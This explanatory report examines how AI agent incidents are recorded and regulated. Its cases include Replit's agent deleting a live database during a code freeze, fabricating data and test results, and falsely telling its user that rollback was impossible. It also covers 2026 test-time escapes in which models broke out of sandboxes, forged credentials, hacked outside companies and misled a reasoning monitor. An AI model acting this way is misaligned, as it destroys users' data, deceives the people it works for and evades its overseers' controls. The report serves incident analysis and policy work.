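In July 2025, Replit's AI coding agent deleted a customer's live database when it was supposed to make no changes. No attacker had planted instructions or stolen a password. Replit's website lets people build software by describing what they want, a practice known as "vibe coding". The customer was Jason Lemkin, an investor and the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who start software companies.

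Lemkin was posting about the project on X, so the story became public almost at once. But most of the details came from Lemkin or from the agent's messages, some of which were false.

### What the agent deleted and what came back

Lemkin was building an app around a database of business contacts. By the eighth day, according to Lemkin, the agent was covering up bugs with fake data and false test results. Lemkin had declared a "code freeze", meaning the agent should change nothing without permission, but on the ninth day it deleted the records.

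When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had "panicked" after its database queries came back empty, and had run commands without permission. It said it had deleted data on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. It also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin's post of 19 July: "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work."

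The agent could delete live records because Replit used a single database for both development and live data. SaaStr admits that nobody there had expected this. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, soon announced that Replit would automatically separate development data from live data and add a planning mode in which the agent can't change anything.

Masad also confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reports Masad's explanation that the agent didn't have access to the right internal documents, which could account for its false answer about the rollback. According to NDTV, Masad promised a refund and a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened", so Replit evidently didn't have a full explanation yet.

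The rest is less certain. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* (2025) shows that the number of lost records comes from the agent's messages in Lemkin's screenshots. The agent was wrong about the backups, so it could also be wrong about the count. Its account of "panic" is even weaker evidence, because a language model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what the software did. The Stack points out that Lemkin never posted the exact prompts or the full sequence of events. It also doubts that a project only days old should be called "production".

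Accounts differ on smaller points too. SaaStr writes that Lemkin gave eleven warnings in capital letters about the code freeze, but The Register mentions them after a different complaint, that the agent had created a database of 4,000 fictional people. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while Fast Company, as reproduced in the Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, credits Replit. Both could be true if Lemkin used Replit's restore function. CPO Magazine's *Replit AI Meltdown Trashes Vibe Coding Project* wrongly reports that the agent deleted the work "irrevocably".

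### Why CVE has no natural place for it

The shared database is the flaw that comes closest to qualifying for a CVE record. The record could list Replit as the affected product and the separation of databases as the fix. But it would be just as accurate if the agent had never deleted anything, and it would have no field for the date of the deletion, the code freeze, the missing contacts or the false answer about recovery.

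Severity scoring doesn't work well either. Four of the eight CVSS properties describe how an attack works. A scorer could rate the damage to Lemkin's data but would have to invent an attacker to rate those four. The incident also can't be listed in the KEV catalogue, because nobody exploited anything.

### Whether it was a security incident

OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*, summarised in Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, uses the Replit case to argue that companies should stop treating AI safety and AI security as separate jobs. Lemkin's agent had permission to delete live data and did so unprompted. An attacker who got instructions into the agent's input could have used the same permission, so removing it prevents deletion in both cases.

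This is sound advice for engineers. Separate databases would have protected Lemkin from both a mistake and an attack, while a filter for planted instructions would not have prevented the mistake. But an incident record should classify events by their cause, and the deletion doesn't count as a security incident just because the same safeguard would also protect against an attack.

Sean McGregor heads the organisation behind the AI Incident Database. McGregor's NIST workshop talk, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), distinguishes security incidents, in which the AI system is the target, from misuse, in which people intentionally use AI to cause harm, and from accidents and malfunctions. Under these definitions, Replit's deletion would be an accident. McGregor also treats misuse as a security incident if a hosted model carried out a request it was supposed to refuse. McGregor asks people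 to name the type, as in "AI security incident" or "AI safety incident", instead of using "AI incident" for everything.

Requiring an attacker noticeably changes the count in small collections. Two of the eight incidents in OWASP's round-up for early 2026 apparently had no attacker. In one, an OpenClaw agent emptied a user's inbox, and in the other, a Meta agent exposed internal data. Under that requirement, at most six of the eight would count.

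If accidents are included, the number of "security incidents" will grow as more people use agents, even if attackers do nothing new. Someone who reads the total as a measure of hostile activity will wrongly conclude that attacks are increasing. But leaving accidents out hides some of the worst damage. EchoLeak has no documented victim, whereas in April 2026 an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and all the backups of PocketOS, a platform for rental businesses. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

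Requiring an adversary is also difficult in practice because the victim may not know whether there was one. If an agent deletes a database because of hidden text in a file, the owner sees the same empty tables that Lemkin saw. An incident database can avoid this problem by accepting events with or without an attacker and recording whether anyone has evidence of one, with "unknown" as a permitted answer. Readers can then count incidents under either definition.

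### What counts as an incident, a hazard or a near miss

Four general databases collect AI failures whether or not there was an attacker, but they don't share a definition of an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares three of these definitions.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm. The harm must be injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human or other protected rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. The OECD classes events that "could plausibly lead to" such an incident as hazards, according to the text of the definition in beSpacific.

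A near miss is an event that almost caused harm. The AI Incident Database (AIID) counts near misses as incidents, since its definition covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system. It has a separate category, "issue", for harm that people only anticipate. The AIAAIC Repository, whose initials stand for AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies, also accepts potential harm, but the event has to be sudden and has to become public. (The laws that require companies to report serious incidents use narrower definitions again.)

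The fourth collection, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, sorts the AIID's reports using categories that MIT researchers developed for AI risks.

| Database | How events get in | What qualifies | What one entry covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Anyone can submit a report, and people review it | Alleged harm or near harm | One event and all the reports about it, sometimes with similar cases as "variants" |
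| OECD monitor | Software selects news articles | Actual harm (incident) or plausible future harm (hazard) | A cluster of articles about the same happening |
| AIAAIC | Accepts public submissions | A sudden public event that causes or could cause harm | One event, with no rule in the definition for repeated failures |
| MIT tracker | Draws on the AIID | Whatever the AIID accepts | The same as in the AIID |

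The Replit case meets all of these definitions, but it could be either a realised incident or a near miss. Lemkin got the data back, but the database was gone for a time and Lemkin had to deal with the consequences. Sidhu and colleagues list the line between the two categories among the field's open problems. They also ask when an incident begins and ends. Lemkin reported false test results, then the deletion, then another breach of the code freeze on 20 July, and an incident database could reasonably list these as one incident or as three.

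### How each database records the deletion

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* combines five press reports in a single entry, dated 18 July 2025. The description is careful, with "reportedly" in nearly every sentence, and it mentions the false answer about the rollback, which it describes as "delaying recovery". A reader can infer that some recovery took place, but the entry doesn't state that the rollback worked. It also omits the shared database, the detail another Replit customer would most need to know.

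The entry lists the systems and harmed parties less carefully. Its "implicated AI systems" include Replit's agent but also the vague "Enterprise AI systems". They don't include Claude Opus 4 or Claude Sonnet 4, which powered the agent according to The Stack, so a search of that field for failures involving Claude would miss this incident. The harmed parties include "developers using Replit in production environments", although the press reports describe harm only to Lemkin's project.

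The OECD's entry, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), makes a more serious error. It gives "permanent data loss" as part of the reason for classifying the event as an incident. The entry is dated 19 July, the day Lemkin announced that the rollback had worked, so the first news articles may not have mentioned the recovery. The event probably still qualifies as an incident because the deletion disrupted Lemkin's work, but anyone who uses the entry to count cases of permanent data loss will count one too many.

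According to the same entry, the agent fabricated data "to cover up the error". In Lemkin's posts, the fake data and false test results came before the deletion and concealed other bugs. The Register lists the 4,000 fictional people as a separate mistake. The OECD's summary merges these events into a story in which the agent destroys the records and then forges replacements. The difference matters for research on AI deception because concealing a deletion would be a much more striking behaviour than filling a test database with invented names.

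An AIAAIC entry would depend on what contributors submit. The case would easily meet the definition, since it was a sudden public event that caused a loss, but the definition wouldn't determine whether the contributor should record that loss as temporary.

The AIID page shows machine-assigned labels for the MIT categories: the cause is "AI", the intent is "unintentional", the timing is "post-deployment" and the risk is "lack of capability or robustness". Each label is defensible, but naming "AI" as the main cause leaves out Replit's decision to keep test data and live data in one database. The risk label also places the deletion under AI system safety instead of privacy and security, so a search of the security category won't find it. In effect, an automated label settles the disagreement between OWASP and McGregor without anyone having to argue for either side.

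The tracker isn't independent of the AIID, so adding their totals would count the same events twice. McGregor put the AIID's total at 6,173 reports in May 2026, while the tracker counted 5,499 AIID reports in March. Some of the difference may be reports that the tracker hadn't processed, so it doesn't measure two months' growth.

### One entry for many losses

The rules for merging cases affect the totals more than any single wrong label does. In the AIID, a later case with the same causes, harms and AI system as an earlier one can become a variant of it, and needs no press coverage of its own. Google's Gemini CLI deleted a user's files in the same month as the Replit case, and this became a separate incident, which makes sense because the system was different. But if Replit's agent had deleted ten more customers' databases in the same way, those could all have been variants of Incident 1152.

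The OECD's monitor can produce a similar result because it groups articles. In July 2026 several developers reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had deleted their files or databases. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) covers all of them in one entry, while PocketOS has its own entry. An analyst who counts entries will conclude that the two cases were equally common. Grouping is reasonable for showing what kinds of failure occur, but measuring how often they occur requires the number of victims, which neither total provides.

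### Forecasts in a database of events

The OECD's monitor takes its material from Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Software then writes a summary and explains the classification. This gives the monitor wide coverage at low cost. The monitor also publishes the explanations with the labels so outsiders can check them, which made the "permanent data loss" error easy to find.

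The method also lets in articles about things that haven't happened. In April 2026 the monitor added an entry for a forecast by the research company Gartner that a quarter of companies' generative AI applications will suffer at least five minor security incidents a year by 2028, up from 9 per cent in 2025. Another entry covers research in which the data security company Rubrik warned that businesses were adopting AI agents faster than they could control them. OECD's *Gartner Warns of Rising Security Incidents in Generative AI Applications by 2028* and OECD's *Rubrik Research Warns of Security Gaps* both label their subject a hazard and explain that no incident had occurred.

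These labels fit the OECD's definition better than they might appear to. A hazard can be a "circumstance" as well as an event, and the widespread use of poorly controlled agents is arguably a circumstance that could lead to harm. Recording hazards is useful in principle, because aviation and other high-risk industries learn a great deal from near misses. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses involving AI, and the OECD's category could help fill that gap.

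The category holds very different things. An agent that tries to delete a database and fails because it lacks permission is a near miss, with a date, a system and a cause that an engineer can investigate. Gartner's forecast has none of these. Rubrik also sells products for the problem it describes, so its marketing schedule may influence when such an entry appears. Anyone using the monitor to count near misses would have to remove the forecasts first. Two entries aren't enough to show how many forecasts there are, and the monitor doesn't present either as an incident.

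### Old faults and a new dependence on the press

The NVD has several of the same problems. Krawczyk and colleagues found that most AIID reports leave optional fields empty and have only the basic details. Sidhu and colleagues found that none of the classification schemes the AIID hosts covers the whole database. The AIID deliberately hosts several schemes, on the assumption that reasonable people will classify the same event differently. Some schemes describe why a system failed and others describe what harm it did, so different labels for the same event don't necessarily contradict each other.

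Other labels are doubtful. OECD's *AI-Generated Code Causes Production Failure and Employee Firing at Indian Startup* (2026) classifies the start-up's production system as critical infrastructure, a term that normally refers to systems such as power grids and hospitals. Lemkin's production database was a similar kind of system, but the monitor classified its deletion as harm to property and business operations. The labels for the AI's task are also inconsistent. Replit's agent is labelled "content generation" and "interaction support/chatbots", neither of which covers deleting a database, while the Rubrik entry about agents in general is labelled "goal-driven organisation". A search for agents using that label would find the Rubrik research release but miss the Replit deletion.

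The four collections depend on journalists, whereas the NVD does not. Journalists, unlike vendors, are keen to publish, but they usually can't see the code or the logs. Replit's case reached the press because Lemkin had an audience, posted screenshots of a dramatic apology and got a public reply from the chief executive. If a company quietly restored its database, the incident would probably appear in none of the four collections.

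Several reports of the same event can also look like stronger evidence than they are. The five articles in the AIID's entry are all based on Lemkin's posts, and some add Masad's reply. The number of articles mostly reflects how good the story is. The AIID has 29 reports about a security robot that fell into a fountain in 2017, but only five about Replit and one about the Gemini CLI deletion.

Trends in news-based data have a related problem. OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. The share could have fallen because AI is failing less often or because newspapers now print more stories about AI companies' finances. According to OECD's *Event Registry data*, the monitor's method also changed in November 2024, so a jump or fall around that date may be due only to the new method.

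Companies could supply much of what the press misses, but McGregor points out that accident records are awkward for them because the same file that helps engineers improve a product could help a customer sue. Security teams have an easier time, since companies are used to working together against attackers. Even for accidents, the information often exists. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services, in which people reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents and automated monitors caught the rest. The monitors' alerts go to the provider's engineers.

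## Models that entered real systems during tests, and the reporting laws

In 2026 several AI models broke into the systems of outside organisations during tests of their hacking ability. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have confirmed cases. The developers hold most of the evidence, in transcripts of what each model wrote and did, so the public record depends heavily on what they choose to publish. In the Replit case, by contrast, the customer published the screenshots.

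Developers run these tests before release to find out which safeguards a model needs, and they switch off some safeguards to see the model's full ability. A common format is "capture the flag", in which the model must break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden text. The test runs in a sandbox, which is meant to keep the model away from real systems.

| Developer | Date of break-in | Who noticed | Developer's public account | Published evidence | Confirmation by an affected party |
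|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 21 July | Reports by both companies and by independent reviewers | Yes |
| Anthropic (first three) | From April | Anthropic, in old transcripts | 30 July | Detailed account and one transcript | None known |
| Anthropic (fourth) | January | Anthropic, in August | September | Short summary | None known |
| Meta | Unclear | Unclear | 5 August | Brief statement | None known |
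| Google | May | Unclear, but Google heard at the end of July | 18 September | Confirmation of a press report | None known |

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models and datasets, was the first to report a break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that an autonomous AI agent had entered part of the company's production systems. Staff had used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and had informed law enforcement, but they didn't know which model was responsible.

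OpenAI didn't know either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI's security team to unusual activity by models taking ExploitGym, a hacking test. On 20 July the team found Hugging Face credentials among files the models had stored on another service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

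According to OpenAI's technical report, the models escaped from the sandbox through previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, a program that supplies software packages. They then searched Hugging Face for answers to the test. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets there and downloaded four private code repositories. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

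OpenAI went public quickly once it made the connection, but its staff had seen warning signs much earlier. In late May, an internal team noticed models leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run and decided the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, they found that someone or something had gained administrator control of Artifactory. They took it offline and made repairs, and the tests resumed on 7 July, four days before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that some of these signals should have led to an earlier response.

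In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That is true of the activity on OpenAI's own network, but the sentence is easy to misread. Anyone who used it to fill in a "discovered by" field would credit OpenAI with finding a break-in that Hugging Face had announced five days earlier.

The evidence is still far better than in the other cases, because the victim, Hugging Face, investigated independently and published its results. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face's post-mortem supports OpenAI's claim that the models were trying to get test answers. Adrien Carreira, who helped write it, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published their own assessment of the models' behaviour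 the same day.

The published reports changed over time. On 28 July OpenAI added that the models had also used four accounts on four other services, and a few more in other tests. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that such changes are not a failure of public reporting if each correction is dated, because readers can then see what a company knew at the time. Incident databases often summarise the first news reports, so they need those dates too.

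A search of CVE records would show only part of what happened. One of the Artifactory flaws is recorded as CVE-2026-66384, but the models used that flaw against OpenAI's own systems, not to reach Hugging Face.

### Anthropic's search of old transcripts

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review began on 23 July and had found three break-ins by the next day. Anthropic notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins.

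All three break-ins happened in tests built by Irregular, a company that develops cybersecurity tests for AI developers. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. This happened in four separate runs.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.
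- An internal research model broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

The first search missed a fourth case, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. Anthropic found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR to review. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts from a much wider range of tests and training runs, and found no other case of similar severity. Anthropic disclosed the fourth case and the scan's results in September.

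In its July account, Anthropic considered the break-ins closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (making models behave as intended). In its September account, it concluded that the models were misaligned, because they dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real and took harmful actions to complete their tasks. It also regretted relying only on what Claude wrote to make strong claims about what Claude believed.

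According to the July account, Opus 4.7 extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. The September account adds that the model deleted records. Anyone who classified the harm in July would therefore have recorded a data breach but not a loss of data.

Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript and withheld the others to protect the affected organisations. METR's agreement gives it access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, so an outsider can check Anthropic's account. But Anthropic hasn't named the organisations, so journalists can't ask them whether they agree with that account.

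According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the break-ins went unnoticed for months partly because the company generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, after the fact. More monitoring should help, but it won't necessarily catch every case. The new monitors Anthropic tried out, which read a model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 case. The model had repeatedly written that its environment was simulated, which led the monitor to accept the claim.

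### Meta and Google

Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during a test, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Fortune (2026) credits the news site The Information with the first report. Meta wouldn't tell NPR (2026) what its model had done after it left the test environment. Irregular had run this test too. In The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026), a spokesperson calls the incident the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed.

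With so little information from Meta, the incident databases had trouble recording the case. The OECD's monitor has two entries that appear to describe the same event, so an analyst who adds up its entries will count Meta's case twice. The entries also disagree about damage. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) reports that the model altered the other company's systems, and classifies this as harm to property and disruption of operations. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) states that no damage occurred.

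Google took the longest to go public after learning of its cases. Gemini models broke into three companies in May, again during tests by Irregular. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google learned of the break-ins at the end of July and felt it didn't have to disclose them. Google confirmed them on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal reported them. By then OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all faced public scrutiny for similar events, so Google must have known that people wanted to know.

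Google may have considered the break-ins minor. Gemini reportedly didn't retrieve any information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). But that would be Google's judgement about other companies' systems, and those companies have made no public statement to compare it with.

### How many incidents there were

| Counting unit | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta | Google | Total |
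|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 2 | 4 | 1 | At least 1 | At least 8 |
| Organisations reported as victims | 1 | At least 4 | 1 | 3 | At least 9 |
| Test runs | Not published | 7 | Not published | Not published | Unknown |
| Causes of the internet access | 1 | 1 | Same as Anthropic's | Probably the same | Probably 2 |

The count of nine victims could be too low or too high. It would rise to 13 if it included the holders of the four accounts that OpenAI's models used on other services. Fourteen more systems installed Mythos 5's package, which would bring the total to 27 if each had a different owner. The nine may also include duplicates, which readers can't check because Hugging Face is the only victim whose name is public. If Irregular gave several developers the same test, with a company name that happened to match a real one, their models may have attacked the same company.

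Test runs are a reasonable unit for counting Anthropic's incidents, where each model worked alone, but not OpenAI's, where models in separate runs shared stolen credentials and continued each other's work. Anthropic's figures allow a rough rate, which is rare in this field. Six of the 141,006 runs in its first review led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. The seventh run was outside that review. The rate is a poor guide to how Claude behaves once it can reach the internet, because Anthropic selected runs in which access was possible and hasn't published how many actually had it.

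An engineer trying to prevent a recurrence might count only two problems. One is the misconfiguration in Irregular's tests, which would account for eight of the nine victims if Google's case had the same cause. The other is OpenAI's sandbox, which the models broke out of.

None of these totals is complete. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so Anthropic treats this case separately. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions another escape at OpenAI, in which a model got out of a sandbox and posted to GitHub. Willison (2026) quotes a news report that Irregular was involved in incidents OpenAI disclosed. Dubach says OpenAI described those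 incidents as separate from the Hugging Face break-in.

The disclosure dates are misleading too. The companies disclosed all these cases between July and September, but the break-ins took place between January and July. A graph of cases by disclosure date would show a sudden rise in the summer, but much of that rise came from companies searching their old transcripts.

### What the reporting laws cover

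Four sets of rules might have required a developer to report these events to a government.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers "serious incidents" involving high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. As Sidhu and colleagues set out, the incident must lead to one of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
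- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider has 2 days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report anything else. It doesn't have to report near misses.

Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Amendments postponed those requirements to 2 December 2027 for one group of systems and 2 August 2028 for another (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Predictable Paths*). The Act also generally excludes research and testing on a model that isn't yet on the market, so most of the cases above could fall outside it.

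The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a better fit. This voluntary code helps developers of the most capable models meet a separate legal duty to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The 2025 text covers serious cybersecurity breaches that a model contributed to, and sets a five-day deadline for reporting them.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. There are four kinds:

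1. Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. As enacted, the law sets the bar at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
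4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't apply if the deception happens in a test designed to bring it out.

The developer has 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but the final version adopts California's definition. The main difference from California's law is the reporting deadline, which is 72 hours according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

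### Testing the laws on the cases

The table assumes that each law was in force and applied to the company, and that the AI Act's exclusion for testing didn't apply. For Article 73, it also assumes that the system was high-risk. "Probably" and "uncertain" mark readings that a lawyer could dispute.

| Case | Article 73 | EU code of practice | SB 53 and RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Uncertain | Probably yes | Uncertain |
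| Anthropic's four cases | Uncertain | Probably yes for at least one | Probably no |
| Meta | Uncertain | Uncertain | Probably no |
| Google | Probably no | Uncertain | Probably no |
| EchoLeak | Probably no | Probably no | No |
| Comment and Control | Probably no | Probably no | No |
| Replit | Probably no | Probably no | No |

It is unclear whether a break-in counts as *serious* harm to property under Article 73. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, and one of Anthropic's victims lost records. This is harm, but the definition sets no threshold for "serious" and leaves unclear whether data is property. If the models copied personal data, a regulator might find a breach of fundamental rights instead. The argument for reporting Google's incident is weaker if Gemini took nothing.

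OpenAI's case is the clearest under the code of practice, because the Hugging Face break-in was a cyberattack in any ordinary sense of the word. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 cases probably qualify too. Too little is public about the Meta and Google cases to tell whether the breaches were serious.

Under the California and New York laws, only the clause on deception could apply, because nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. OpenAI's models forged administrator credentials and got around controls on their internet access, which could be called deception against the developer. The exception for tests doesn't clearly apply, because ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, not whether models would attack OpenAI's own network. But the behaviour must also show a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI described the incident as a "warning shot" about loss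 of control, which is evidence of higher risk, while the models' narrow focus on getting test answers is evidence against it.

Anthropic's cases fit the clause less well because the internet connection was already open and Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal what it had done.

EchoLeak and Comment and Control don't meet the reporting thresholds because researchers demonstrated the attacks and nobody has documented a victim. Incident-reporting rules aren't meant to replace CVE records for such flaws. Replit's agent did cause harm, but the customer recovered the data. The agent's false statements misled the customer, not the model's developer, and were unrelated to catastrophic risk.

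So a US state law aimed at the most advanced AI models might not have required a report on any of these seven entries. The lawmakers were concerned with mass casualties, and a low reporting threshold would send a small office more minor reports than it could handle. Some legislators wanted more, and a letter to Meta from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal "disclosure obligations for frontier model evaluations" and for standards on testing and containment.

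### What a deadline can and can't do

Deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident, and this matters more than their length. If all the break-ins had been reportable, OpenAI would have met every deadline, because it published its first account a day after linking its models to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic published six days after discovery, which would have met California's 15-day deadline but missed New York's 3-day one, although it could have filed a report with the authorities sooner. Google took seven weeks and would have missed every deadline.

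The reporting deadline for Anthropic's oldest case wouldn't have started running in January, when the break-in happened, because nobody knew about it until August. To cover incidents that a company hasn't noticed, a reporting law would need to be combined with a duty to monitor, or at least to keep the evidence. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the AI Act requires companies to keep certain logs for at least six months, and warn that a slow attack could outlast that period. Anthropic found the January break-in more than six months after it happened, and by then a company that kept its logs for only the minimum period could have deleted the evidence.

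By 27 June, OpenAI's responders knew that models in a test were leaving messages for each other and using Artifactory to probe the network. If that had been reportable, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, in the middle of the break-in, and New York's 72-hour deadline on 30 June, well before it. Because the serious harm came later, a law that required reports only after serious harm couldn't have required a warning, though one that covered near misses might have. It is hard to know whether a warning would have changed anything, since OpenAI's own staff had the information and didn't grasp its significance.

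### When reports are confidential

A mandatory report doesn't necessarily add anything to the public record. SB 53, as enacted, exempts incident reports from California's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of anonymised, combined information. If Google had reported its cases confidentially in August, the public would have known no more than it did before The Wall Street Journal's article.

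Anonymised totals are also hard to combine with other records. If a summary lists three reports received by the office in a year, a reader can't tell whether they cover cases already in the newspapers, other cases or a mixture, so adding them to a public database could count the same events twice. The reader also can't tell whether a break-in at three companies produced one report or three, unless the office publishes its counting rule.

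There are good reasons to keep the full reports confidential, though. The victims did nothing to cause these incidents, and naming a company that had weak passwords could invite more attacks. Reports may also describe flaws that the software's maker hasn't fixed yet. OpenAI told Artifactory's developer, JFrog, about the flaws so that it could prepare patches, and an early public report could have put JFrog's other customers at risk. Transcripts can also contain working credentials and personal data. Some of the 23 experts who contributed to *Beyond Predictable Paths* worried about leaks from incident reports and attacks on the reporting systems themselves. Attackers would have a strong reason to target a government archive that explained how recent break-ins were done.

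Companies may also be more candid in private, where a report is less likely to help a customer sue.

Companies can even solve a case by exchanging information confidentially when a public statement hasn't been enough. Hugging Face's public statement on 16 July didn't lead OpenAI to its own models. The two companies made the connection on 20 July, when they privately compared stolen credentials and server names that neither could safely have published at the time. A government office that received reports from both sides could make the same comparison for companies that don't already talk to each other.

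Irregular's misconfiguration is the best example of what such an office might achieve. It affected at least two developers, and probably three. If one of them had noticed and reported it in the spring, the office could have privately told the others to stop their tests. This would have helped even if outsiders never saw the report, but they would have had no way to check whether the office had acted on it.

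Making the report and the public entry separate documents would remove much of the conflict. The public entry can usually include the date of the break-in, the developer, the number of victims, the general cause and who noticed it, without helping an attacker or identifying a victim. Anthropic's July account included nearly all of these details for its first three cases, six days after the company found them, and withheld most of the transcripts. The office could hold the sensitive evidence and give both documents the same reference number, so that its annual totals could be matched with the public entries.

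## The Agent Incident Registry: what 487 records can show

The Agent Incident Registry (AIR) is a public catalogue of accidents, attacks and security flaws involving AI agents. The paper *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes the catalogue's first 487 records, which cover events that became public between 2022 and 5 September 2026. Each record has a permanent number, such as AIR-2025-0061 for Replit's deleted database, and the registry's website calls the project "CVE for agent incidents".

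Unlike CVE, AIR accepts events as well as flaws, whether or not there was an attacker. It covers only cases where something specific to agents played a part, such as tool use or authority delegated by a user, which also distinguishes it from general incident databases. It includes self-driving cars and robots but excludes deepfakes, disputes over training data, and chatbots that merely say something offensive.

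### How an event becomes a record

The team searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, researchers' write-ups, court documents and the press, and found 602 candidates. Many described the same event, so the team looked for shared links or quotations, matching vendors and dates, and similar titles. One person, the curator, checked every proposed match. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records.

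Each record needs a supporting word-for-word quotation from a web page the team has retrieved. The team quarantines leads without one and excludes them from all totals. The quarantine held 52 leads when the team froze the data for analysis. Thirty records rely on second-hand reports because the original source was unavailable, and the team marks these as medium confidence.

A quotation proves only that somebody made a claim. For example, the Replit agent's count of the data it had deleted would satisfy the quotation rule, even though the same agent was wrong about the backups.

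One record can represent an event, an attack campaign, a coordinated advisory or a single flaw. A malware campaign with thousands of downloads therefore counts as one record, as does the incident involving Jason Lemkin's database. A flaw and a later attack that exploits it get separate records only if the attack has its own source and raises a separate question about harm.

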